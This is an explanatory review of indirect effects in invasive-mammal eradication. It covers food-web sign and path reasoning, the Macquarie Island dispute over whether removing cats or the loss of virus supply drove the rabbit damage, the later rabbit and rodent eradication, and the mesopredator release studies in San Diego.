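# Indirect effects and mesopredator release in pest eradication programs

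## Why removing one pest changes more than one species

Pest eradication programs remove introduced animals, most often rats, from places where they harm native wildlife, most often islands. The pest usually interacts with more species than the ones the program aims to protect. It eats some, is eaten by others and competes with others, so removing it changes the numbers of several species, and some of those changes can work against the program's purpose. Ecologists call a change that reaches one species through another an indirect effect. A much-discussed example is mesopredator release, in which people remove a larger predator such as the cat, a smaller one such as the rat becomes more numerous, and the smaller predator then eats more of the prey they shared.

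### Why people clear islands of mammals

Islands make up about 5% of the Earth's land, but 75% of the known extinctions of birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles since 1500 happened on them, according to *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates* (Holmes, Spatz and colleagues, 2019). They rank cats and rats as the most damaging invaders. Cats kill adult birds and chicks, while rats mostly take eggs and nestlings. On Gough Island in the South Atlantic, mice are the only mammal that Holmes and colleagues list as a threat to five endangered birds. Rabbits damage vegetation, including the plants that birds nest under.

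Eradication means removing every individual of a species from an area, while control only keeps numbers down for as long as someone funds it. On Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, land crabs interfere so much with traps and poison bait that managers do not consider rat eradication feasible, though they can lower rat numbers in small areas for short periods. Managers can scale back a control program if they see harmful side effects, but eradication ends every effect the animal had, wanted or unwanted, and is hard to reverse.

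Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool*, counted 1,550 eradication attempts on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. Of these, 820 targeted rats, 117 cats, 91 mice and 89 rabbits or hares. Excluding unfinished attempts and islands that were later reinvaded, 88% eliminated the target species; the rate for mice was 73%, the lowest of any group. These rates don't measure whether native species recovered, which seems to vary a good deal with the island. The modelling study *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals on insular threatened vertebrate populations* estimated that managing the relevant mammals could prevent 41–75% of predicted future losses of island populations. Such management could halve the risk for highly threatened birds and mammals on small, dry islands but might achieve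 little on large, wet ones.

### Direct, indirect and net effects

One species affects another directly when no third species is involved, as when a cat eats a petrel, and indirectly when the effect passes through at least one other species. Its net effect on the other species is the sum of the direct effect and all the indirect ones.

Russell gives an example from the Farallon Islands off San Francisco in *Indirect Effects of Introduced Predators on Seabird Islands*. About half of the world's Ashy storm petrels breed on these islands, and between 1972 and 1992 the petrels on Southeast Farallon Island declined by 34%. The introduced mice there are not significant predators of petrels, but they harm them indirectly by keeping burrowing owls on the island. The owls arrive on migration in autumn, just as mouse numbers surge. Most feed for a few days and fly back to the mainland, but a few stay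 the winter and switch to eating petrels when the petrels arrive at the start of spring.

Some relations between species look direct but are indirect. Desert ants and rodents harm each other only by eating the same seeds, so Macmillan's *Communities are organized into food webs*, part of an ecology textbook, classes their competition as an indirect effect.

A predator can also affect the species its prey eats without changing the number of prey. The same textbook describes an experiment in which researchers caged patches of grass with grasshoppers alone, with grasshoppers and normal spiders, or with grasshoppers and spiders whose mouthparts they had glued shut. The glued spiders could not kill anything, but they reduced damage to the grass about as much as normal spiders did, because the grasshoppers hid instead of feeding. Grasshopper numbers were the same with either kind of spider. Counting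 rats before and after a cat eradication on an island could therefore miss part of the cats' effect.

The effect of removing a pest also depends on what was limiting the species below it in the food chain. Limitation is top-down when predators or disease hold numbers down, and bottom-up when food does. Removing cats should let rats increase if cats were keeping them scarce, but should do very little if rats are already as numerous as their food allows. Observation alone can mislead. In a pond survey that Macmillan reports, ponds with more algae also had more of the tiny animals that graze on algae, which suggested limitation by food. When researchers added fish that eat the grazers, the grazers declined and the algae increased, which suggested limitation by predators. Many communities are limited in both ways at once.

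### The two-species model

The simplest account of predation includes only two populations, a predator and its prey. TIEE's *Creating Qualitative Models in the Classroom Setting*, teaching material from the Ecological Society of America, describes their interaction as a loop. When predators increase, they deplete their prey, and the shortage of food then reduces the number of predators. When predators decline, the prey recover, and the extra food lets the predators increase again. This is negative feedback, because an increase in either population leads to changes that push it back down.

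Without the predator, the prey in this model lose fewer animals while their births go on as before, so they increase, either without end or up to whatever ceiling the model sets. Changing the birth rate or the predator's appetite changes how much the prey gain, but it cannot turn the gain into a loss, because the predator's only effect on the prey is harmful. If the predator is a cat and the prey is a seabird, removing cats must help the seabird in this model.

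The model's prediction is certain because the model holds every other species fixed. It treats the bird's other predators, its competitors, the plants that shelter its nests and the diseases it carries as constants, or leaves them out. If rats also raid the nests, a two-species model of cats and birds includes the deaths they cause in the bird's background death rate, which stays the same when the cats are removed. The model therefore can't represent mesopredator release, which changes that rate.

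The model can also be right about the prey and still be a poor guide. If the prey are rabbits, it predicts that removing cats will increase their numbers. *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues, 2009) reported such an increase on subantarctic Macquarie Island, although the cause there is disputed. Managers need to know what will happen to the plants, since they don't remove cats to help rabbits, but the model includes only cats and rabbits.

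### The sign of a path

When a third species is involved, removing a pest can do harm. Multiplying the signs of the direct links along a path gives the direction of the indirect effect. A link is positive if more of the first species means more of the second, and negative if it means less. Two negative links make a positive effect, so a species benefits from its enemy's enemy.

| Path | First link | Second link | Sign of the path | Result of removing the first species, by this path alone |
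|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat → rat → bird | − (cats kill rats) | − (rats eat eggs and chicks) | + | Birds lose |
| Cat → rabbit → plant | − (cats kill rabbits) | − (rabbits eat plants) | + | Plants lose |
| Rabbit → cat → bird | + (rabbits feed cats) | − (cats kill birds) | − | Birds gain |

Cats protect plants indirectly by killing rats that eat them. This is a trophic cascade, an effect that runs down a food chain. Cats do not eat plants, so no direct harm offsets the benefit. Cats also protect birds by reducing the number of rats, but they kill birds too, so their net effect on birds depends on which effect is larger.

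The path from rabbit to bird is negative because abundant rabbits support more cats than the birds alone could, and those cats kill more birds. Ecologists call this hyperpredation. Removing the rabbits should eventually reduce the number of cats, but in the meantime the cats are hungry. *Potential problems of removing one invasive species at a time* (Ballari, Kuebbing and Nuñez, 2016) points out that a predator deprived of its introduced prey may turn to native prey instead. Removing rabbits can therefore help the birds by reducing the number of cats and harm them by changing what each cat eats.

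Longer chains follow the same rule. Fish eat dragonfly larvae, adult dragonflies eat bees and flies, and bees and flies pollinate plants. The signs are minus, minus and plus, which multiply to a plus, so fish in a pond should benefit the flowers on its bank. Macmillan describes a field study that supports this prediction. Ponds without fish had more dragonflies and fewer pollinator visits along the shore, and at least one plant species there was likely to produce fewer seeds.

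### Why the sign is not enough

The sign of an effect shows its direction but not its size, so when two paths of opposite sign link the same two species, as they do with cats and birds, the signs alone don't determine the net effect.

Higashi and Nakajima (1995), in *Indirect Effects in Ecological Interaction Networks I. The Chain Rule Approach*, worked out how the sizes combine. Let *a*ᵢⱼ be the change in species *i*'s growth rate when species *j* becomes slightly more abundant, and let *a*ᵢᵢ, normally negative, be the strength with which species *i* damps changes in its own numbers. They define the direct effect of *j* on *i* as

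*d*ᵢⱼ = −*a*ᵢⱼ / *a*ᵢᵢ

A species that damps itself only weakly therefore shifts further under the same push. The effect along a path is the product of the direct effects on its links, and the total is the sum over all paths:

*S* = (*I* + *D* + *D*² + *D*³ + …) *R*

Here *D* is the table of all the direct effects, *D*² covers every path of two links, *D*³ every path of three, and so on. *I* is the initial push, and *R* converts a sustained push on a species' growth rate into a change in its abundance. The sign rule is this formula with the sizes of the effects left out.

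A hypothetical example shows how the sizes of the effects can determine whether removing cats helps birds. Suppose one extra unit of cats directly lowers birds by 0.5 and lowers rats by 0.8, and one extra unit of rats lowers birds by 0.4. The indirect effect of cats on birds through rats is (−0.8) × (−0.4) = +0.32. Ignoring any feedback from the birds, the net effect of cats is −0.5 + 0.32 = −0.18, so birds gain when the cats are removed. If one extra unit of rats instead lowers birds by 0.8, the indirect effect is +0.64 and the net effect is +0.14, so the same eradication harms the birds even though every sign in the diagram is unchanged.

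Higashi and Nakajima also warn that a net effect close to the direct effect does not show that the indirect effects are weak. Large indirect effects may be cancelling each other out, and a small change in the network can then upset the balance. They derive the formula for a small disturbance to a stable system at equilibrium, but killing every cat on an island is a large disturbance. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why an eradication's outcome is uncertain than for calculating that outcome.

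In *Act for the best, prepare for the worst*, Willacy, Legge and McDonald-Madden (2025) modelled what would happen to red-tailed tropicbirds, a ground-nesting seabird, if managers eradicated the cats on Christmas Island but left the rats. Cats there eat both the birds and the rats. On average, 69% of monitored nests failed before cat control began and 37% afterwards, though the causes of many failures are unknown. In the model, the tropicbirds recover quickly once the cats are gone, as long as rats destroy no more nests than they do now. In 2018, rats took 6% of the nests under study. If rats destroy more than 40% of nests, the modelled population shrinks by about 1% a year, and at 70% it dies out in 17 years. In all these cases, cats have a positive indirect effect on tropicbirds because they eat rats.

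### Islands with more than one invader

Indirect effects matter largely because many islands have more than one introduced mammal. Holmes and colleagues examined 1,279 islands that are home to highly threatened vertebrates and found non-native mammals on 743 of them, or 58%. The median invaded island had four such species. This report calls an island multiply invaded only if its introduced species also affect one another, which a species count cannot establish.

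It is less clear how common multiple invasions are on the islands where eradication is most likely to happen. Willacy and colleagues cite the same work for the claim that over half of the important islands where eradication is feasible have multiple invasive species. But the 107 islands that Holmes and colleagues judged ready for a project by 2020 had a median of one invasive mammal. That median counts only mammals known or suspected to harm a threatened vertebrate, so it could leave out a mammal that does harm only as food for another species' predator.

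Managers on such islands can often deal with only one invader at a time, as Ballari and colleagues note. They found eight studies, with 128 comparisons in total, that compared native species in the presence of two invasive vertebrates with native species after one was removed. On average, the natives did slightly worse after the removal. This result is weak evidence about cats and rats, because 93 of the comparisons concerned invasive fish and only 19 came from islands.

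Planning tools can overlook the same indirect effects as the two-species model. To rank their islands, Holmes and colleagues multiplied three numbers for each threatened species and summed the results: its extinction risk, the island's share of its breeding islands, and the severity of the most harmful invader present. Eradicating an invader sets its severity to zero, so under this scoring a removal can never raise the risk. That is reasonable for a first sorting of more than a thousand islands, but planners for any one island would need to assess the complications of removing only some of the invaders, which Holmes and colleagues state they did not do.

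The argument for considering the whole ecosystem when removing a pest goes back to Zavaleta, Hobbs and Mooney (2001), in *Viewing invasive species removal in a whole-ecosystem context*. They expected unwanted side effects to become more likely as the number of interacting invaders grows, and where invaders have been present long enough to eliminate native species and take over their roles. They advised working out the food web and each species' role in it, and making eradication part of a wider process of assessment and restoration. The food web has to be worked out separately for each island, because the same animal can have quite different roles. Russell notes that rats are often the top predators on islands off northeastern New Zealand, are food for cats in the Falklands, and now harm seabirds on French Mediterranean islands mainly by competing for burrows.

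## Macquarie Island: cats, rabbits, a virus and the vegetation

Macquarie Island lies 1,500 km south-east of Tasmania and is 34 km long and 5 km wide. In the 1990s its introduced mammals were cats, rabbits, ship rats and house mice. Managers removed the cats first, and within a few years rabbits had stripped much of the tall vegetation. Ecologists disagree about the cause of the damage because supplies of a virus that had kept rabbits scarce ran short just as the last cats were being removed.

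### From the first cats to the last

Sealers discovered the island in 1810 and brought cats within about ten years. Rabbits followed in 1878, according to the Australian Antarctic Division, so cats had by then lived on other prey for some 60 years. By the 1950s botanists were warning that rabbits were destroying the vegetation, and poisoning trials did little to help. In 1968 managers introduced the European rabbit flea, which carries the Myxoma virus between rabbits, and in 1978 they released the virus, which causes the often fatal disease myxomatosis. According to the Division, rabbits fell from a peak of 130,000 in 1978 to about 20,000, and the vegetation recovered substantially within eight to ten years.

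These population figures are rough. In *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore*, Terauds, Doube and colleagues (2014) estimated that there were over 350,000 rabbits at the peak in the late 1970s and under 30,000 during the low of the 1980s and early 1990s. Their totals are higher partly because a thermal camera had shown that observers with binoculars were missing many rabbits. Both sets of figures show the collapse after 1978.

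Cats were killing about 60,000 burrowing seabirds a year before the virus was introduced, by an estimate from the early 1970s. According to the Division, the virus made this worse, because cats with fewer rabbits to eat switched to seabirds and were doing them serious harm by the mid-1980s. If so, rabbit control harmed birds indirectly, though cats were already killing many seabirds while rabbits were plentiful.

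Accounts differ on when the campaign against cats began. The Division dates the eradication programme to 1985. *Eradication of cats (Felis catus) from subantarctic Macquarie Island* (Robinson and Copson, 2014) describes 22 years of control from 1974, two years of heavier effort, and a dedicated eradication programme from 1998. Staff caught 761 cats between 1996 and 2002, over 6,298 days of fieldwork and 216,574 trap nights (one trap set for one night). They first used mainly cage traps and shooting, then caught most of the remaining cats in leg-hold traps. The South China Morning Post dates the last cat's death to June 2000, while several papers, including *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, give 2001 as the year of eradication.

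Rabbits were already increasing by then. Terauds and colleagues trace the rise from the late 1990s to a peak of about 221,000 in 2005. Bradshaw (2004) saw the effects when he walked south from the Australian research station to Cabbage Cove, named for its dense stands of Macquarie Island cabbage. The hillsides were bare. The cabbage had disappeared in less than two years, and the tussock grass had shrunk to dry clumps riddled with tunnels.

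### How the researchers measured the damage

In their 2009 study, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues combined three kinds of data. They estimated the island's rabbit numbers by scaling up the parks service's regular counts in fixed areas. They then used regression models to test how well different variables predicted those numbers, including the presence of cats, the presence of the virus and several measures of climate.

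*Changes in vegetation on Macquarie Island 2000 to 2007* (Bergstrom, Kiefer and colleagues, 2013) compares two surveys of 18 plots, each 25 m², in a range of vegetation types. Kiefer surveyed the plots in 2001, estimating by eye how much ground each plant species covered in five one-metre squares per plot, and the team repeated the survey in April 2007. They also recorded bare ground and dead vegetation.

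To extend the comparison to the whole island, the researchers used a Landsat satellite image from December 2000 and a sharper QuickBird image from March 2007, which they reduced to match Landsat's 25-metre pixels. They corrected both images for terrain, lighting and atmosphere, since a small misalignment can look like a change in the vegetation. The images come from different months, so some of the difference between them may be seasonal.

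*While the cat's away*, Innovations Report's copy of the study's press release, reports that nearly 40% of the island's area had changed by 2007, and almost 20% had changed moderately or severely. Complex vegetation had turned into short grazed lawn or bare ground. Few people have disputed this part of the work. Kirkpatrick's *The importance of integrating science and management* (2009) also reports massive changes in the cover of tall tussock and megaherbs, the large-leaved plants typical of subantarctic islands.

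The researchers concluded that the loss of cats had let rabbits return to the numbers seen before control began, and that the rabbits had then devastated the vegetation. This is a trophic cascade and not mesopredator release in the strict sense, since rabbits are herbivores and do not eat the seabirds that cats eat. (The authors do call the cat a mesopredator in their abstract, but in relation to the island's rats and mice it was the larger predator.)

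They also used data on cat diets to suggest that 103,000 mice and 36,600 rats had entered the system since the cats disappeared. An increase in rats could also have been mesopredator release, but these figures were inferred from what the cats used to eat rather than from rodent counts.

### The virus ran short as the cats disappeared

Later in 2009, in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, Dowding, Murphy and colleagues accepted that rabbits had done severe damage, but not that the loss of cats alone explained the increase in rabbits. They proposed that it resulted from some combination of fewer releases of the virus, abundant food after 20 years of regrowth, release from cat predation, and climate.

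Their main evidence is the interrupted supply of the virus. The disease did not sustain itself well enough in the island's conditions, so staff had to release more virus almost every year. From early 1999 to late 2000 they could get no new stock. The manufacturer produced a last batch in October 2000, with an expiry date of April 2002, and staff used it irregularly over smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006. The original models could not reflect these changes because they treated the virus as either present or absent, and so counted it as present at full strength until 2006.

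Dowding and colleagues also suspected that the virus had become less effective. Blood samples from 2004 showed that many live rabbits carried antibodies, so they had been exposed to the virus and had not died of it, at least not yet. Dowding and colleagues cautioned that this did not establish resistance. Springer (2016), in *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*, later cited the same kind of evidence as showing resistance, a conclusion it cannot support. Springer worked for the parks service that had run the cat eradication and had co-written the 2009 comment.

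Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues, in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, answered with new data on the number of rabbits that staff hit each year with air-gun pellets soaked in the virus. Hits dropped in 2000, but in later years they were generally within or above the earlier range. This is fair evidence against the claim that releases dwindled, but weaker evidence against the claim that the virus was failing, because a pellet soaked in expired virus still counts as a hit. Total hits also don't show how much of the island staff covered. If staff concentrated on the worst areas, as Dowding and colleagues report, the total could have held steady while rabbits elsewhere went untreated.

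### Food, earlier rabbit peaks and what cats could eat

Dowding and colleagues think regrown vegetation almost certainly helped rabbits increase quickly after 2000. Their opponents did not answer this directly, and the models in their reply include no measure of food. But food alone cannot explain the timing, because much of the vegetation had recovered by the late 1980s and rabbits stayed scarce for another decade. Something else must have kept rabbit numbers low, and abundant food would have sped up the increase once that limit weakened.

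Food may also explain why the increase ended. Rabbit numbers began to fall before the later eradication, when there were no cats or fresh virus to reduce them. Dowding and colleagues took this as a sign that vegetation at least partly limits rabbits. Bergstrom and colleagues agreed that rabbits might by then be short of food, but said they were still waiting for data to support this.

The rabbits' history is another reason to doubt that cats controlled them. Rabbits became established in the nineteenth century, when cats were already present. Their numbers were high around 1950 and in 1965–66, before cat control began, and again in 1977–78, only a few years after it began. Bergstrom and colleagues replied that seabirds had been far more numerous when rabbits arrived, so cats had plenty of other prey. Seabirds were still a significant part of the cats' diet in the early 1970s, but by 1997,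 after the seabirds had declined, rabbits were the only dominant item.

This is plausible, but plentiful seabirds could also have supported more cats, which might then have eaten more rabbits. That would be hyperpredation with the roles of the native and introduced prey reversed. Without figures for the number of cats and what each one ate, it is unclear whether seabirds, as alternative prey, reduced or increased predation on rabbits. The argument from alternative prey fits the first decades after 1878 better than the peak of 1977–78, when seabirds were probably much scarcer.

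Dowding and colleagues mention a possibility that would reconcile the two sides. Studies in semi-arid Australia have found that predators can hold rabbits down when rabbits are scarce, but cannot bring them back under control once they are numerous. On Macquarie, cats might have kept rabbit numbers low through the 1980s and 1990s, but only because the virus had reduced them. They add that there is no evidence for or against this.

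The disagreement over cat diets is mainly about rabbit births. By the original study's calculation, the cat population could eat between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits, most or all of the rabbits then on the island. Dowding and colleagues pointed out that births replace the rabbits eaten. In the 1974–75 season each breeding female produced 19.3 young on average, so even 2,000 females would produce almost 40,000 young in a year. The reply does not address this point.

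The objection undermines the claim that cats ate enough rabbits to control them, but it does not show that they ate too few. Rabbit numbers stayed low for years, so most of those young must have died. If the upper figure of 13,700 is yearly, cats could have taken about a third of them. Whether this kept rabbit numbers down depends on how many would have died anyway from disease, cold or hunger, which nobody had measured.

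The two sides also disagreed about how far rabbit numbers had recovered. In 2005 the parks service added count areas, mostly on the coast, where rabbits seemed to be increasing fastest. Rabbit numbers return to their pre-virus level only in the estimates that include these new areas. On the original areas, numbers in 2005 and 2006 were about half those of 1978. Bergstrom and colleagues defended the fuller estimates, citing an independent report. The later reconstruction by Terauds and colleagues falls between the two sets of estimates, with a second peak a little over 60% as high as the first.

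Dowding and colleagues thought the 2009 study presented the damage as unprecedented, even though the island's vegetation had recovered from heavy grazing before. Bergstrom and colleagues denied this and pointed to three places where they had described earlier damage, including a prediction from 1960 that rabbits would destroy the grassland. They added that the current losses might well still be unprecedented, and that Tasmania had listed four of the island's plant species as endangered. Springer nevertheless repeated in 2016 that Bergstrom and colleagues had ignored the overgrazing of earlier decades.

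### What the re-estimated models can show

For their reply, Bergstrom and colleagues refitted their models for 1991–2006, using both sets of rabbit estimates and replacing the present-or-absent virus variable with the yearly number of hits. The models predict the base-10 logarithm of rabbit numbers, so each effect multiplies the number of rabbits. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published coefficients.

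| Rabbit estimates | Effect of cats being absent | Effect of one virus hit | Cat effect as a multiple | Yearly hits needed to offset the cat effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (Model 1) | +0.165 (*p* = 0.004) | −0.00034 (*p* = 0.033) | about 1.5 | about 485 |
| Higher (Model 3) | +0.248 (*p* = 0.007) | −0.00039 (*p* = 0.11) | about 1.8 | about 640 |

The authors calculated that removing cats added about 20,000 rabbits on the lower estimates and about 40,000 on the higher ones. They called the effect of the virus small, and not statistically significant on the higher estimates. They concluded that cats had been exerting top-down control of rabbits.

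These coefficients do not justify the word "small". The cat coefficient measures the whole difference between an island with cats and one without, while the virus coefficient measures the effect of hitting a single rabbit. Comparing them requires multiplying the virus coefficient by the number of hits in a year. Losing 200 hits a year would multiply rabbit numbers by about 1.2, less than losing the cats would, but losing 1,000 would multiply them by 2.2 to 2.5, more than losing the cats would.

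The comparison therefore depends on how many rabbits staff hit in a normal year. The published chart of yearly hits has a scale that runs to 1,600, so the total was probably well above 640 in some years. Those years may predate the model, which starts in 1991, while the chart starts in 1981. Even so, the published numbers are consistent with a virus effect as large as the cat effect, or larger.

The lack of statistical significance with the higher estimates is also weak evidence against an effect of the virus. The coefficient is less certain there, but it is slightly larger than the significant one from the lower estimates.

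The result also depends on assumptions about the virus. Because the last batch of virus expired in 2002, Bergstrom and colleagues set the number of hits to 1 for each year from 2003 to 2006, regardless of what staff had recorded. This conceded a point to their critics and probably describes those years better than the raw totals do. They also assumed that each hit was equally effective from 1991 to 2002, which their critics doubted. Under these assumptions, the virus variable falls almost to nothing two or three years after the last cat died, and both the loss of cats and the fall in the virus variable last until the end of the data.

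The models can therefore separate the effect of cats from that of the virus only by using the variation in hits before 2003 and the few years around 2001. The chart of hits has no entries for 1992 or 1993, so the analysis seems to rest on about 14 yearly values. Rabbit numbers in one year also depend heavily on numbers the year before. In a series this short, any lasting change that began around 2000, such as a run of warm autumns, would tend to predict the increase. Autumn temperatures were above average in four of the six years after 2001, which may have helped young rabbits survive.

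A larger problem is that the effect of cats may have depended on the virus. Rabbits with myxomatosis go blind but keep moving about, so cats may catch them easily, including some that would have recovered. The models have no term for this, so in them removing cats multiplies rabbit numbers by the same factor whether the virus is plentiful or gone. Estimating how one effect depends on the other would require observations of all four combinations of cats and virus, but the island's history includes only three.

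| | Virus in good supply | Virus absent or running short |
|---|---|---|
| **Cats present** | 1980s to late 1990s: few rabbits | Before 1978: many rabbits |
| **Cats absent** | No such period | From 2001: rabbits rise to a peak, then decline |

Bergstrom and colleagues classed the virus as present throughout, so the case missing from their data was an island with neither cats nor virus. They reported that they could not estimate an interaction for that reason. On Dowding and colleagues' account, the missing case is an island without cats but with a good supply of virus. Managers had planned for that case, and nobody knows whether rabbits would have stayed scarce, increased more slowly or increased just as fast.

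In the top row of the table, where cats were present throughout, rabbits were numerous before the virus and scarce after it. Cats alone were therefore not enough to keep rabbits scarce, and the virus made a very large difference. The bottom row cannot show how much the loss of cats added to the increase in rabbits. It probably added something, since both sides list it as a cause and cats ate a lot of rabbits, but the data are not enough to support the claim that the increase "can be clearly ascribed" to removing cats.

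### Whether managers foresaw it, and what the AU$24 million was for

The press release presented the damage as a lesson about unplanned indirect effects. Dowding and colleagues answered that the 1996 plan for removing the cats had noted that rabbits might increase and had included a budget for more virus to control them. Nobody knew that the virus would become unavailable. Bergstrom and colleagues granted that the plan mentioned the risk, but only in a single sentence. They wrote that it focused mainly on how rabbit control would affect the remaining seabirds, and that other publications from the time assumed the vegetation would go on recovering.

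Both descriptions can be true. The planners knew that removing cats would tend to increase rabbit numbers, but they relied on the virus alone to prevent this and had no substitute when the supply failed. Bergstrom and colleagues argued that managers who expected a large increase would have tried other control methods as soon as they learned that virus production was ending, and would have secured full funding earlier. That criticism holds whether cats or the virus had done more to limit the rabbits.

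*Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* states that further conservation action on the island would cost more than AU$24 million. This figure was the budget for eradicating rabbits, rats and mice together, as the Australian Antarctic Division said when the study came out. The paper gives it directly after a warning that managers who ignore indirect effects face substantial costs, and many readers took it as the cost of having removed the cats.

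Managers had intended since at least 1991 to eradicate those three species, or control them over the long term, once suitable methods existed. Most of the money went on bait, ships and helicopters, which would have cost about the same if cats had still been present and there had been fewer rabbits. Dowding and colleagues were therefore right that the sum was not an additional cost of the cat eradication, although the damage may have made the work more urgent and the money easier to obtain.

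Bergstrom's team had also suggested that one larger programme might have worked better than removing species in steps. In principle this would have avoided the problem, but it was not feasible in the 1990s. According to Springer, when planning for the joint eradication began in 2004, the largest island where anyone had tried to remove ship rats covered about 1,000 hectares, and the largest for house mice about 800. Macquarie covers 12,785 hectares. In practice, the choice was between removing cats first and leaving them to kill seabirds until the methods improved.

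### What seabirds gained from the loss of cats

Biologists have implicated cats in the extinction of two land birds found only on Macquarie and in the threatened status of six seabird species. Dowding and colleagues objected that Bergstrom and colleagues had left these harms out of their 2009 assessment of the eradication. Bergstrom and colleagues replied that they had called the eradication much-needed and had never questioned whether it should have gone ahead. But they had also written that the conservation investment in the island had "largely been lost", which is hard to defend if the birds are included.

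Some seabirds returned quickly. In May 2000, about a month before the last cat died, researchers confirmed that grey petrels were breeding on the island again after an absence of more than 80 years. Cape petrels bred there for the first time on record. Blue petrels and fairy prions, which had survived on offshore rock stacks, began to recolonise the main island. All of this happened while rats were still present and rabbits were increasing.

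Bird, Fuller and Shaw (2024), in *Patterns of recovery in extant and extirpated seabirds*, followed four burrowing species for longer, comparing surveys from 1976–1979 and 2017–2018 and using monitoring plots for the years between. After the cats were gone, blue petrels increased by 14% a year and grey petrels by 10%, fast enough to double in roughly five and seven years respectively, but both species were still rare in 2018. Antarctic prions and white-headed petrels, which had never disappeared from the island, increased by only about 1% a year.

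The paper attributes the faster growth to small starting numbers, birds arriving from elsewhere, and access to the best nesting ground. The two returning species settled on steep, dry, west-facing slopes, and less than 5% of their range overlapped with that of the other two species, which nested in wetter and poorer places. The growth rates since 2001 include several years after the rabbits, rats and mice had gone, so they do not measure the effect of removing cats alone. They show, however, that the loss of vegetation did not stop the two species from returning.

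### Removing rabbits, rats and mice together

In late 2004 the parks service began planning to eradicate all three species together, and in June 2007 the Tasmanian and Australian governments committed AU$24.7 million. The same poison bait kills all three, so one operation was cheaper than three. A joint operation would also leave no introduced mammal to benefit from the removal of another.

The first baiting attempt, in the winter of 2010, failed because of the weather. According to Springer, the helicopters could not take off for three weeks in the middle of the season and left after baiting about 8% of the island. The bait also killed birds that scavenged poisoned carcasses. Before trying again, the team released a second rabbit virus, rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, on grated carrots at ten sites in February 2011. It killed an estimated 80–90% of the rabbits, and their bodies had time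 to decay before the next baiting. Searchers found 0.11 dead animals per hectare after the 2011 baiting, compared with 0.93 per hectare baited in 2010.

Helicopters covered the whole island twice in May and June 2011 and returned to selected areas by mid-July. Hunters with trained dogs then looked for survivors. The planners had expected that more than a hundred rabbits might survive, but the teams found and killed only 13, the last in November 2011. They kept searching until March 2014, walking more than 92,000 km, and brought in dogs trained to find rodents. With no further sign of any of the three species, the parks service declared the eradication a success that year. It cost about AU$20 million, less than the budget.

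This operation had its own indirect effects, including the loss of rabbits as food for skuas, large predatory seabirds that had already suffered from the poison. The vegetation responded as Dowding and colleagues had expected from earlier recoveries. Surveys in the summers of 2012–13 and 2013–14 found tussock grass, Macquarie Island cabbage and other large herbs growing back, and one tussock species that rabbits had confined to a few sites was spreading. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island albatrosses breed easier after rabbit eradication* reports rapid regrowth on the slopes where albatrosses nest and early improvements in their breeding. Rabbits had damaged the albatrosses' nesting habitat but had not preyed on the birds.

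Ten years after the declaration, AAP's *Remote island's 'miraculous' pest-free transformation* described head-high grasses and flourishing megaherbs, and reported scientists' concerns about avian influenza and new invasive species. The researchers who surveyed the petrels wrote in The Conversation's *Ridding Macquarie Island of pests pays off as seabirds come back* that species listed as threatened had recovered enough for governments to remove them from the list. In August 2026, ACAP, the international agreement on albatross and petrel conservation, was still presenting the 2024 survey results as its news on the island's grey petrels. The growth rates in that survey end in 2018, only four years after the declaration. Because burrowing petrels breed slowly, much of their response to the loss of rats may still be to come.

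## How mesopredator release works

In mesopredator release, the smaller predator competes with the larger one for prey, unlike the rabbits on Macquarie Island, which did not compete with cats. Ecologists named the process when they studied patches of scrub in a Californian city, where the larger predator was the coyote.

### Coyotes, cats and birds in San Diego

As San Diego grew, builders left many steep canyons undeveloped, and these became isolated patches of native scrub. Soulé, Bolger and colleagues (1988), in *Reconstructed Dynamics of Rapid Extinctions of Chaparral-Requiring Birds in Urban Habitat Islands*, surveyed 37 of these patches, ranging from 0.4 to 104 hectares, for eight bird species that need scrub to breed. The area of scrub and the time since development isolated the patch explained most of the variation in the number of species. The researchers also suggested that coyotes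 help the birds because they keep down foxes and domestic cats but rarely eat birds themselves. They proposed that the smaller predators would kill more birds where coyotes disappeared, and called this mesopredator release.

Their evidence for that part was weak. They learned which predators lived in each canyon mainly from questionnaires to residents, and scored the canyons from 1 to 3, giving a 3 to those with coyotes and no foxes. Canyons with higher scores had more bird species, but the correlation was only 0.35, compared with 0.80 for the area of scrub and −0.67 for the time since isolation. Only five canyons scored a 3, and development had isolated all five within the previous 20 years, so birds may have survived there simply because they had less time to die out.

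In *Mesopredator release and avifaunal extinctions in a fragmented system*, Crooks and Soulé (1999) went back to 28 of the patches and measured predators directly. Between 1995 and 1997 they counted visits to track stations for five days in each season, and in spring 1997 they surveyed the scrub birds. The index of smaller predators (cats, grey foxes, opossums, raccoons and skunks) was more than twice as high in patches that coyotes never visited as in the others. Patches with coyotes also had more bird species. Patch area and age accounted for 74% of the variation in the number of bird species, and adding the presence of coyotes raised this to 89%.

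The link between the smaller predators and the birds was weaker. After allowing for area and age, the negative effect on bird species had a *p*-value of 0.10 for all smaller predators together, 0.08 for cats and 0.03 for raccoons. The method kept any variable with a *p*-value up to 0.15, a generous limit. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that birds did well where there were coyotes than that they did well because there were fewer smaller predators.

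Changes over time give some support to the first half of the chain. Coyotes came and went in 13 of the patches, and smaller predators visited those patches more often in the seasons without coyotes. Differences in size or age between patches cannot explain that. However, track counts rise when animals become more active as well as when they become more numerous. The researchers surveyed the birds in only one spring, so they could not check whether birds declined after coyotes left.

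Crooks and Soulé found cat remains in 21% of 219 coyote droppings, and coyotes killed a quarter of the radio-collared cats. But the researchers thought coyotes might affect cats most through the cats' owners, 46% of whom kept their cats indoors more when they believed coyotes were nearby. From a survey of residents, they estimated that about 35 hunting cats live around a 20-hectare patch with 100 homes and bring home about 525 birds a year. Some scrub bird species number no more than ten in a patch that size, so even a small share of the catch could eliminate them. The size of that share is unclear. Of the 21 birds the researchers identified, 95% were native, but native birds are not necessarily scrub specialists.

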